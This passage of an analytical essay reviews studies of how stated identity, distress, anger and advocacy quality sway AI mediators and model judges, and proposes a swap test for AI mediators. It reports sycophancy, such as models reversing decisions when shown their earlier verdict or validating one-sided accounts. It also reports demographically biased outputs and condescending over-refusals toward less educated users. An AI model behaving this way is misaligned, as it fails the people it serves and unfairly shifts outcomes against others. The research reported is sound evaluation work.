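### Gains in one task, losses in another

Results from other hiring audits vary. Among those that Karvonen and Marks summarise, An and colleagues (2025) found race and gender gaps of only 1 to 2%, while Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) found bias against candidates with disabilities. The tenant's claim to be a disabled veteran might therefore count against her. Tamkin and colleagues tested neither health nor veteran status, so their results don't show whether it would.

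Kearney and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B on several tasks. They took real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people whose demographic details were on record, and added the same question to the end of each for the models to answer. A fair model would have given everyone the same answer, because the questions either had a factual answer or included all the relevant details.

| Question | What the researchers compared | Main differences |
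|---|---|---|
| Salary | Suggested starting pay | Lower for non-white users than white ones; higher for women with Llama 3 and for non-binary people with Qwen3 |
| Government benefits | Chance of telling the user they qualify | Lower for women and non-binary people than for men, with both models |
| Legal rights | Chance of an answer that favours the user over an opponent | Higher for women and non-binary people with Llama 3; higher for Black users and lower for mixed-ethnicity users with Qwen3 |

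With Llama 3, a woman would therefore do better than a man on legal questions and worse on benefits. Black users got lower salary suggestions here, though the models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black candidates for interviews.

The legal questions are the most relevant to a dispute, since each concerns the user's rights against someone else, such as an employer who wants to track the user's phone. Across demographic groups, the two models' biases on these questions tended to be in opposite directions (correlation of −0.52).

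These effects are small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400, and the legal differences by gender and ethnicity appear to be about one percentage point when the model is undecided. The researchers also chose the legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where an irrelevant clue is most likely to change the answer. The conversations differed in more than style, and some users may have stated their identity. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans or Britons.

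### When an opponent supplies the identity

The landlord could mention the tenant's background himself, for example by writing "my tenant, who is from China, says she cleaned the oven". *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether such a label affects how much a model agrees with a statement. Four models each rated 4,800 short statements on social and political topics, first with no source and then with various sources, including "a person from China". The ten conditions produced 192,000 ratings.

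The Chinese label lowered agreement in all four models. The largest overall drop was 6.18 points out of 100, in DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed. On politics and international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.43 points and Grok 2's by 14.22. Agreement fell by only 2.64 points in OpenAI's o3-mini, and Mistral's drop of 4.51 was not statistically significant. These figures compare agreement under the Chinese label with agreement when no source was given. Several models also agreed less when given other sources, so nationality may explain only part of the drop.

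The direction also depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's and Mistral's agreement was about one point higher for statements attributed to Chinese people and one to two points lower for statements attributed to Americans.

DeepSeek's scores for a statement supporting Taiwan's independence suggest a reason. It gave the statement 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have penalised the speaker for not matching what it expected of the group. A mediator might similarly doubt a disabled tenant who says she scrubbed the oven herself. Photographs of the oven would limit the damage in her case, but there is no similar evidence for a political opinion.

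### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

A party who mentions a disadvantage in the hope of patience may get poorer service. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native English speakers than for users with no biography. Accuracy fell most for users described as both.

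Claude Opus refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it had no user biography. GPT-4 almost never refused. The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users. Claude sometimes declined because a question seemed beyond the user's life experience, even though it answered the same question correctly for others.

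Foreign origin had a less consistent effect. Claude did worse than usual for highly educated users from Iran, but better for those from China. The biographies were also exaggerated. Models wrote most of them, and some described village life in broken English, which real disputants seldom do.

The models in that study are now old, but the concern about fluency remains. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help, and found substantially worse replies to the least fluent versions than to the most fluent. The models reproduced broader qualities of the prompt, such as its word choice and rhetorical quality, but not its spelling mistakes.

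That is a problem for a mediator whose job is to restate each side's position. It might summarise a letting agent's polished message clearly but garble the best argument of a tenant who writes English as a second language. The tenant can't solve this by saying that English isn't her first language, because saying so might itself lower the quality of the reply. She might do better to write in her own language and have someone translate. Yildirim found that newer commercial models scored lower after a user mentioned a mental health condition, which is another reason to expect that disclosure can reduce the quality of help.

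### Causes that the writer never gave

A model can also accept the identity, respond kindly and misunderstand the person. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed a sentence such as "I'm Black" before social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. They removed posts that already mentioned an identity, so nothing in the remaining posts linked the distress to the added identity. Six models replied to versions of each post that added a marginalised identity, a majority identity such as "I'm White", an ordinary role such as "I'm a student", or nothing.

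Each model recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources at similar rates for marginalised and majority identities, with differences of less than 2 percentage points. The explanation of the distress did change. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6% of replies on one collection of posts and 8.7% on another, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. For immigrants, its rates were 14% and 34%.

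On posts without suicidal content, which are closer to the tenant's message, the six models together blamed a marginalised identity in 5.8% of replies and a majority identity in 0.3%. The rate for immigrants was 14.3%. These figures also depend on a model's labels, since GPT-5-nano judged which replies counted as blame, but one of the researchers checked 50 replies and agreed with 49 of the labels.

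In one case, the writer was worried about rent. When the writer said "I'm White", the reply referred to "financial worries". When the writer said "I'm an immigrant", the reply used almost the same sentence but referred to "your immigration status" instead. If a mediator sympathized this way with a tenant who needs her money by Friday, the landlord would read that she is anxious about her visa. He can do nothing about that, and he would miss the chance to pay her sooner in exchange for a slightly larger deduction.

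Models also acknowledge some identities more often than others. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) analysed 450 replies to mental health questions. The user's identity was acknowledged in 39 replies to users who said they were LGBTQIA+ and in 2 replies to users who said they were straight.

An operator can reduce the false explanations. When Goel and colleagues gave the models a response protocol developed with a clinician, attribution to identity fell below 1% on both main collections. But the models also engaged less with identity in general, which would be a loss for someone whose identity really is part of the problem.

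### Audits of two-party disputes

Nearly all of these studies involve one person and no opponent. The closest exception is *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler and colleagues, 2024). The researchers described 29 disagreements between married couples, over matters such as childcare, chores and money, and asked thirteen models "Who is right?", requiring them to pick one partner. The researchers implied gender through names such as Emma and Jack, and swapped them so that each appeared in both positions.

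All thirteen models favoured women over people with gender-neutral names, and favoured both over men. Levy and colleagues scored a choice of the first person as −1 and the second as +1. They then subtracted the average score when the woman came first from the average when the man came first. A model with a difference of B chose the woman in (B + 2)/4 of mixed couples. GPT-4o had a B of 0.386, so it sided with the woman about 60% of the time. Across the thirteen models, the share ranged from 55% to 82%.

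The models also tended to side with the partner in the traditional wife's role, even if that partner had a man's name. In one scenario, one partner insists that the other stay home with the children, but the other wants the option to work. Supporting the second partner could reflect a reasonable dislike of one spouse controlling the other, so it isn't clear evidence of gender bias. The effect of the names is clearer evidence, because swapping them changed nothing else about the quarrel.

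Levy and colleagues concluded that safety training reduces the bias, based mainly on OpenAI's later models being less biased than its earlier ones. Their figures for other developers don't support this. On their overall bias measure, the four models without reported safety training average 0.33 and the five with it average 0.36.

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested whether a stated identity makes a listener give way. Two AI agents discussed a question, and one sometimes learned the other's demographic identity. When they disagreed, GLM 4.7 Flash moved towards the other agent's position more often if that agent was described as Black rather than white. It also moved more often towards a female peer than a male one when the peer was described as human. GLM 4.7 Flash was the only model for which the pattern was significant on all three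 benchmarks.

Neither experiment had a mediator or settlement terms. No known published audit changes a party's stated identity in an AI-mediated dispute and compares the terms the AI proposes. Hale and Gratch name bias as a threat to a mediator's neutrality. They also warn that models may read emotions from a Western perspective, which could worsen outcomes in disputes between people from different cultures. Their participants were based in America.

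### When identity is evidence

Hiding every identity from the mediator as a remedy would make some claims impossible to understand. Suppose the landlord charged the tenant £200 for cleaning but charged nothing to the tenants of three similar flats, whose check-out reports show equally dirty ovens. She is Black and the other tenants are white, and she says he charged her because of her race. Her race is then part of the evidence, and an instruction to imagine the parties without protected characteristics would remove the comparison on which her claim depends.

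The mediator can ask whether the identity changes what somebody did, what somebody owes or how the sessions should run. It does in the discrimination claim. "As a disabled veteran, I can't afford to lose this money" doesn't show that the identity changes any of these, though the tenant may have a need that prompted it. Goel and colleagues recommend that models ask for clarification before they connect an identity to someone's distress, and a mediator could do the same here. Asking also makes a false claim harder to use, because a tenant who invented the identity would have to explain what it has to do with the oven, and the landlord could answer.

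Changing only the claimant's identity is a poor test of how a mediator handles discrimination claims. Suppose a Black tenant complains that she has to pay a charge that three white tenants do not. If the tester makes her white, she no longer differs in race from the other tenants, and the mediator would be right to respond differently. A better test reverses everybody's race, so that a white tenant pays and three Black tenants do not. If the proposed terms still differ between the two versions, the model is treating the same allegation differently depending on who makes it. This method suits disability less well, because the law requires adjustments for disabled people that it doesn't require for others.

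Some people would go further and defend favouring disadvantaged groups in general. Tamkin and colleagues leave that debate open and offer their instructions as a way to control the strength of the preference. Such a policy may have merits for a university or an employer, which can adopt it openly and answer for it, but a mediator would be applying it at the landlord's expense and without telling him.

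### A gamble for the person who claims an identity

Whether claiming an identity helps a party depends on which way the mediator leans. The evidence shows no general direction, as it has changed with the model, the group, the task and even the company described in the prompt. Suppose that a tenant gains £40 by making the claim on six platforms out of ten and loses £40 on the other four. A tenant who makes the claim without knowing the platform gains £8 on average. A tenant who can test each platform first, and makes the claim only where it works, gains £24 on average.

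As with claims of distress, a letting agent could run such tests more easily than a tenant, but the results may stop being valid when the operator changes the model or its instructions. False claims of identity also carry a risk that false distress doesn't, because an opponent can sometimes check them. If the landlord has a reference from the tenant's employer covering the years when she claims to have served in the military, he can use it to discredit her account of the cleaning as well.

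Claiming a protected identity can hurt a party's case, and this risk is least fair to people who are telling the truth. Someone who invents a disability can leave it out whenever mentioning it seems likely to hurt, but a disabled tenant who needs shorter sessions has to ask for them. She can lower the risk by describing the need ("I can manage forty minutes at a time") without naming the condition. The platform can lower it further by keeping such requests, as with crisis messages, away from the model that proposes the terms.

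## Tests in which the model hears both sides

When a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord is being unfair, the chatbot hears only her side. Most tests of sycophancy and emotional prompts also give the model only one side. A mediator hears from the landlord too, which could reduce the effect of the tenant's appeal, cancel it or leave it unchanged.

### What an opponent changes

When the model hears both sides, the landlord can correct the tenant's false claims, and a sycophantic model can't please the tenant without displeasing the landlord. But one of them has to speak first, and that might help or hurt their case regardless of the facts about the carpet.

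Researchers can detect some of this by describing the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each side, in separate conversations. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes such a test, using conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. A model shows "moral sycophancy" if it clears both people in the same conflict. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, a tester who gave such a model only one side's account would conclude that it favours that side. Neither side's result predicts what the model would propose with both parties in the same conversation.

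One-user tests are still useful for finding which cues a model responds to. The results in *SyPS* (2026) suggest that tests with a single neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, because real users often express distress or a wish for validation. But a cue that changes a model's opinion of an absent landlord may have much less effect in a shared thread, where the landlord can reply.

Talking alone with a chatbot beforehand can also affect a mediation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those given a sycophantic model rated their own behaviour about one point more right than the other participants rated theirs, and were about half a point less willing to repair the conflict.

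Suppose the tenant and landlord each spend the evening before the mediation with a chatbot like that. The tenant now expects an adjudicator to award the landlord £330, and the landlord expects £470. If each would still give up £50 to avoid the wait, she will let him keep at most £380 and he will accept no less than £420. The mediator then has no figure that both would accept, although neither has made an appeal to it.

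### Two advocates and a model judge

The most detailed two-sided test concerns legal decisions rather than settlements. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis measured how much a model's decision depends on which side argues better. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer, so a model could be persuaded either way.

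Suttle and Lillis used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as advocates. The four models wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. In each trial, a model acting as judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, then named a winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates. The study ran 24,000 trials with 20 judges, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so better cases alone probably don't explain why an advocate kept winning.

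For each pair of advocates, they calculated the judge's persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Adding 0.5 to p gives the stronger advocate's share of wins.

Every judge was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. On average across the pairs, the stronger advocate won 58 to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most unequal pair, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

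The table gives results for seven of the judges. Its last two columns come from follow-up tests. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the judge first decided a case without reading any arguments, then again after reading one argument for the opposite result.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average pair | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Decision changes after a one-sided argument |
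|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

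GPT-5.1 and Magistral Small look identical in the first two columns, but probably for different reasons. After reading an argument only for the other side, GPT-5.1 usually kept its first decision, while Magistral changed its decision 86% of the time. When it read arguments for both sides, Magistral seems to have had trouble telling which was better.

GPT-5 nano is the extreme case, with the lowest average persuadability of all 20 judges. But reversing the order of the two sides changed its winner in 58% of trials, so it chose the same position in the prompt more often than the same party. A mediator like this could seem admirably unmoved by the tenant's distress while also failing to weigh the evidence.

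### Who speaks first, and what persuades

According to the detailed results, two of the 20 judges significantly favoured the party presented first and five favoured the party presented second. The total in the text is eight, not seven. Mistral Small had the strongest bias, choosing the first party only 35% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis argue that changing the order has effects beyond randomness, because the judges were usually more consistent when they decided without arguments. That is convincing for GPT-5 nano but doubtful for the most consistent judges. Without arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs of a model that consistent would disagree by chance in roughly 8 to 15% of cases. Reversing the order changed the winner it picked in 11% of cases, which is within that range.

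In another version of the one-sided test, the judge saw its earlier decision before reading the opposing argument. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often in this version, in 11% of trials instead of 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision more often, in 55% instead of 11%, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, in 88% instead of 29%. The researchers attribute the Claude results to sycophancy from post-training, and suggest that hearing both sides largely neutralises it because there is no single user's position to agree with.

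If the same is true of mediators, an appeal may work best when one party objects in private after the mediator has proposed a figure. In the experiments where models reversed their verdicts after a challenge, the challenge also came from only one side.

It is less clear what made the better advocates persuasive. To test whether legal content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates each argue against a copy of itself, with one side given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beforehand. The side with the summary took between 51% and 68% of the wins in each of the eight comparisons. But only one difference was significant on its own, and the comparisons are not independent because they share two advocates and four judges.

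In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were also easier to persuade in American cases than in Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, so they may be better at recognising strong legal arguments in American cases. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference could be due to the particular cases chosen.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently did. The model judges therefore seem to respond to some features of an argument that trained people don't value.

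The effect of making more arguments varied by judge. Five judges, including all four versions of Qwen, significantly favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1 favoured the advocate who made fewer.

The experiment didn't test emotional appeals, so it doesn't show how much the tenant's panic attacks would sway a model. It does show that a model can be swayed by how well someone argues even when it also hears from their opponent. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, warns that this could give a structural advantage to people who can afford the best advocates, human or AI. He adds that nobody knows whether human judges are any less persuadable, since finding out would require experiments on judges. In a deposit dispute, the letting agent would probably have the better advocate, though a good chatbot might reduce the tenant's disadvantage.

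### An AI mediator in live disputes

Hale and Gratch tested actual mediation by recruiting 164 people to play the seller in the basketball jersey dispute, with GPT-4o always playing the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, people recruited online with no professional training mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology, which real mediators usually have to find out for themselves.

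On a scale from 0 to 1, the seller's negative emotion fell from an average of 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it. It did not fall significantly after a human mediator's message. People may calm down after an outburst anyway, so the researchers also marked the points in the unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. They found no significant fall there either, which makes it more likely that the AI's messages had a calming effect.

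That effect may apply mainly to anger. The measure combined anger, fear and sadness, as scored by another model, GPT-4.1. Its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Researchers who rely on such labels could easily miscount appeals. For example, when Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o label messages from the same jersey dispute, it classified a buyer's plea about a sick nephew as fear.

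About 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended without agreement, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences were not significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a drop from 54% to 47%, which would take roughly 800 disputes in each group. Overall, 53% of the disputes failed, far more than the 19% of disputes between two people that failed in Rakshit and colleagues' data. GPT-4o may have been an unusually difficult buyer, so the results may not carry over to disputes between two people.

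The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the parties cared about different things, those with an AI mediator tended to reach more valuable agreements overall, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Suggesting terms more often may help both parties, but it also gives an appeal more chances to influence the terms.

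The study can't show whether the AI mediator favoured anyone. The buyer's script included the sick nephew in all three conditions, and the researchers never moved the nephew to the seller's script or swapped the parties' tones. If the mediator pressed sellers harder out of sympathy for the nephew, the settlements would reflect that, but the experiment couldn't separate this effect from other influences.

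*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, reports two earlier studies in which no AI mediated live. In the first, GPT-4 read 1,782 completed disputes and rated, from 1 to 10, how much the parties needed a mediator at each moment. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that did not settle and 3.2 in those that did, and they were higher where the parties reported more frustration. In the second, 106 raters compared an AI message with one by a novice human mediator, and 71 preferred the AI's.

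In the second study, novice human mediators handled 98 disputes. In the half where the mediator's timing was closest to when GPT-4o would have stepped in, 11% failed, compared with 29% in the other half. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o's timing was better. Hale and colleagues counted the timing as a perfect match if the mediator never stepped in and GPT-4o wouldn't have either, and such calm disputes would probably have settled anyway.

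Researchers can also simulate the parties. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, generated over 14,000 mediations from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. They varied how assertive and cooperative the parties were, but not how distressed. They measured agreement, satisfaction, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit, so their results don't show which party got the better terms.

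No published test appears to have compared the terms an AI mediator proposes when one party is distressed with those it proposes when the other party is distressed in the same dispute.

### A two-party swap test

Suppose two former flatmates, A and B, disagree over how to share a returned deposit of £1,000. A tester writes a message that adds nothing about the money: "I've had panic attacks all week, and losing this will ruin me." The mediator sees four versions of the dispute, in which the message comes from A, B, both or neither. Whoever doesn't send it sends a calm message of the same length, perhaps about the bus journey home, because extra text alone might change a model's answer.

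The tester fixes all the other messages in advance. B's generosity therefore can't explain the results, because B sends the same words however much A suffers. A speaks first in half the runs, and B speaks first in the rest.

| Who sends the distress message | Amount the mediator proposes for A |
|---|---|
| Neither | £500 |
| A only | £560 |
| B only | £470 |
| Both | £530 |

The swap effect is half the difference between the two middle rows:

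(£560 − £470) / 2 = £45.

The tester halves the difference because moving the message from B to A both gives A the benefit of the appeal and takes that benefit away from B. The appeal is therefore worth £45 on average to whoever makes it.

The calculation also removes advantages unrelated to distress. If A had a receipt worth £100, the two proposals might rise to £660 and £570, but the swap effect would still be £45. Suttle and Lillis assigned their advocates to sides at random for the same reason.

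The version with no distress shows whether the appeal helps both people equally. Here the appeal gains A £60 but B only £30, perhaps because the mediator sees A as the weaker party. This version can also reveal an effect that the swap misses. If the mediator proposed £550 for A whichever of them was distressed, the swap effect would be zero, but A would still gain £50, and B lose £50, compared with the £500 proposed for A when both are calm.

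When both parties send the message, the tester can find out whether one appeal offsets the other. If the effects add up, A should get £500 + £60 − £30 = £530, as in the table, and B can recover £30 by responding with his own appeal. If A got £560 even when both were distressed, B's appeal would have had no effect, perhaps because the mediator had already accepted A as the victim. The mediator might also stop the session without proposing anything when both parties are distressed, so the tester should report how often that happens.

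If the proposals vary by chance with a standard deviation of £80, 50 runs of each version would estimate the swap effect to within about £16 either way, with 95% confidence. Those runs would cover only this dispute, so the tester would need to repeat the test with many others, including some where the evidence clearly favours one side.

### Requests to concede, pauses and real evidence

The same formula works for other outcomes. Suppose the mediator addresses 30% of its requests for concessions to A when A is distressed, and 60% when B is. Half the difference is −15 percentage points, so being distressed lowers a party's share of the requests by 15 points. Whoever counts the requests shouldn't know which party was distressed, since that knowledge could affect how they count borderline cases.

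For each pause, the tester should record who triggered it, how long it lasted and who lost out from the delay. The person who lost out may be the one the pause was meant to help.

Fixed messages work well for testing a mediator's first proposal, but later in the session B's scripted reply may no longer fit what the mediator said. Measuring a whole session therefore requires live parties, whose own sympathy can affect the result. The tester can separate the mediator's sympathy from the parties' by showing the distress message to everyone in some sessions and only to the mediator in others. If A gains £45 when everyone sees it and £10 when only the mediator does, most of the gain probably depends on B knowing about A's distress. Human parties would be best for this test, because models playing the parties might have learned the same caring habits as the mediator.

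GPT-5 nano's results suggest also including some runs in which A produces a genuine receipt that justifies another £100. A good mediator would raise A's amount by about £100 for the receipt and by nothing for the distress. If neither changes the amount, the mediator may be ignoring what the parties write.

### A penalty for anger

A mediator might also cost an angry party money. Hale and Gratch told their mediators that hostile language was a reason to step in, so an angry party could receive more corrections, and perhaps more requests to concede.

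To test the effect of anger, the tester replaces the distress message with an angry one that adds no facts, such as "I'm furious, and I'm sick of being treated like this." If the mediator proposes £460 for A when A is angry and £540 for A when B is angry, the swap effect is (£460 − £540) / 2 = −£40. The minus sign means that expressing anger costs a person £40.

The effect could also be positive. A mediator that wants an agreement might offer more to the angry party because that party seems likely to walk out. This would be outcome favour too, and it would reward people for threatening to leave.

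A mediator can reasonably ask someone to stop insulting the other party, so the tester should count such requests separately from requests to accept less money. The tester should also use two angry messages, one aimed at the situation and one that insults the opponent. If the mediator steps in only after the insult and proposes the same split in both cases, it is not penalising anger.

The test needs the calm version as a baseline. Suppose the tester compared only a distressed A with an angry A, and found that the distressed one got £100 more. The mediator might have added £100 for distress, taken £100 away for anger, or done some of each. An operator trying to correct the mediator needs to know which, because telling it to ignore pleas for sympathy would not help someone who is losing money because they are angry.

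## What practitioners and systems in use report

No one has published a swap test of an AI mediator, so the remaining evidence comes from practice. Mediators can describe how emotional parties affect them, and some AI dispute services publish their rules. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, but it helps show where an appeal might work.

### Mediators on emotion and bad faith

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, for about an hour each. They recruited through public directories, law school staff and other mediators, and stopped when interviews no longer raised new themes. The mediators had between one and 38 years of experience. Nine handled workplace conflicts, seven family or divorce cases, six business disputes and four small claims, and some worked in several fields.

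The interviews are good evidence of how mediators think about their work, but weaker evidence of what they do in practice, because the mediators are describing their own behavior. The interviews also cover the help mediators want from AI, not how an AI mediator responds to a party who pleads with it.

The mediators saw emotions, including their own, as something to manage. One, whom the study calls Mae, said she aimed to be "the thermostat, not the thermometer". Another, Caleb, preferred to meet people privately first, because someone who complains about the temperature of a room may be upset about a relative who died of pneumonia.

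A third, Ivy, wanted a "tone-meter" that would reword hostile messages. In her example, a parent swears at the other and writes "you know you were supposed to pick up the kids". The polite version is "I thought you were picking up our child". It keeps the missed pick-up but drops the claim that the other parent knew about the arrangement, so a deliberate breach looks like a misunderstanding.

Caleb also described a human mediator losing his neutrality. While mediating between Central American and Armenian students who often fought, Caleb brought in a junior colleague, Jose, who shared the Central American students' background. Those students chatted to Jose in Spanish slang, and Caleb said Jose got caught up in the emotion and began passing judgment. The Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled. Nobody had pleaded for sympathy, but the story illustrates a check on partiality,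 because the other side noticed and could leave. A landlord can't notice and leave if the tenant wins over an AI mediator in a private channel.

Some human mediators change the terms on purpose. Stephen recalled a divorce in which the husband "wanted the wife on the street", and said he worked on the husband until the couple reached a fair agreement. That may have been outcome favour, or the wife may have been entitled to everything she got. Sophie, who also mediates divorces, thought pushing an agreement on people was overstepping. An AI mediator that moved £40 towards a distressed tenant would break the professional codes, but it might be no more partial than some human mediators.

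The bad faith the mediators described was mostly obstruction and concealment, not feigned distress. Four of them had dealt with obstructive lawyers, some of whom may gain from a longer dispute because they charge by time. Noah handled this by concentrating on the chief executive or finance director in the room and keeping the lawyer in the background. Concealment was harder to handle. Ivy thought a 30-minute session with a couple had gone well until the husband messaged her afterwards to say his wife was verbally abusive. She said she wouldn't have noticed otherwise.

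### Tasks mediators would and wouldn't hand over

Garcia Ayala and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 mediators were interested in AI that supports a session without taking it over, ten wanted live notes or suggested questions, and eight wanted help drafting agreements. The researchers did not count which tasks mediators refused to delegate.

Opinions differed most on suggesting terms, the task where an appeal could do the most damage. Owen and Omar said decisions belong to the parties. Lina thought AI could replace judges but not mediators, because mediation depends on trust and emotion. In one of her cases, an AI tool had suggested a settlement figure, and the parties became so anchored to it that talks stalled. Sophie wanted AI to tell overconfident parties their chances, which she felt unable to do herself. She could also imagine AI running sessions while mediators read the transcripts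 and stepped in only when something went wrong.

The researchers also asked whose interests an AI agent would serve if the mediator, the parties, the host institution and the paying client wanted different things. They warned that a company that charges per agreement may end up with one that favours whoever can decide fastest. In the deposit dispute, that incentive could lead the agent to press the distressed tenant rather than sympathise with her, because if she seems ready to accept anything to end the argument, pressing her is the quickest way to close the case.

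The researchers then sketched some hypothetical agents to see what might go wrong. One would screen couples for domestic abuse by analysing their words, faces and hesitations. The researchers expected it could label a calm abuser "cooperative" and a traumatised victim "unstable", so that visible distress would count against the person showing it. Nobody has built or tested this agent, so the failure is a prediction. But some existing screening tools detect as few as 30% of cases of partner violence, which is a reason for caution.

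Even a correct warning could harm the victim. Ana, a divorce mediator, sometimes accepts cases with signs of abuse if the affected person clearly wants to proceed. She described a client who would knowingly give up some legal rights to get out of a marriage quickly. An agent that stopped every such mediation would take that option away from her client. Her example also shows that someone who makes an unusually generous offer may understand what they are giving up and think it is worth it.

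### An AI arbitrator for construction claims

The best-documented AI dispute service decides cases instead of mediating them. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which helped write the Model Standards for mediators, opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes based on documents, without witnesses, and both parties must opt in. The AAA's *Release Notes* show that, as of July 2026, the service still handled only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California.

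According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, each party submits its arguments and evidence, and the system summarises them for the parties to correct. It then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

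These rules contain no provision on emotional or irrelevant material. They limit the AI and the human arbitrator to considering the "position, argument, and evidence" in a party's submissions. This excludes an emotional appeal made by phone, but not one made in a written statement. The rules also require respectful and honest behaviour, so a party may not invent an illness but may describe a real one at length.

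A party could also make an appeal when checking the system's summary of their case. In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, an AAA podcast, its then chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said that people accept unwelcome results more readily when they feel understood. The system therefore restates each party's case, followed by the question "Did I get it right?" A homeowner could reply that the summary leaves out how miserable she was without a kitchen. The missing kitchen is evidence if she is claiming the cost of meals out, but her misery alone probably adds nothing to a claim for building costs. The human arbitrator can see her feedback either way.

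It's uncertain how well human review would catch a draft award that had shifted out of sympathy. Suppose the evidence shows that a builder is owed $20,000, but the draft awards $18,000 after the homeowner writes about her illness. The arbitrator sees a reasoned award of $18,000 and has no draft written without the account of her illness to compare it with. The draft's reasons may not mention the illness. In experiments, judges and model judges gave reasons that left out what had influenced them. The arbitrator has also read about the illness and may feel sympathy too.

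*The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the AAA's website, acknowledges the fear that arbitrators will rubber-stamp drafts. Its only response is that its author prefers to believe they will be extra vigilant. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that a court case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, raised the related question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role.

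The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's AI arbitrator had not issued an award as of March 2026. The AAA advertises decisions 20 to 25% faster and savings of at least 35%, the same figures it attributed to early testing in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the service opened. These figures measure speed and cost and don't show who gets better terms. The AAA says on a page about guardrails and oversight that it evaluates the system for potential bias.

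Outsiders may be able to test roughly whether emotional appeals affect the AI Arbitrator's decisions. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which lets one party obtain a non-binding decision produced with the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A contractor could submit a plain statement and an emotional one, then compare the simulated awards. A researcher could do the same with invented disputes, if the terms of use allow it. A party who found that the emotional version won more would have a good reason to file it, though the human arbitrator might still correct the award.

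### Why other disputes leave more room

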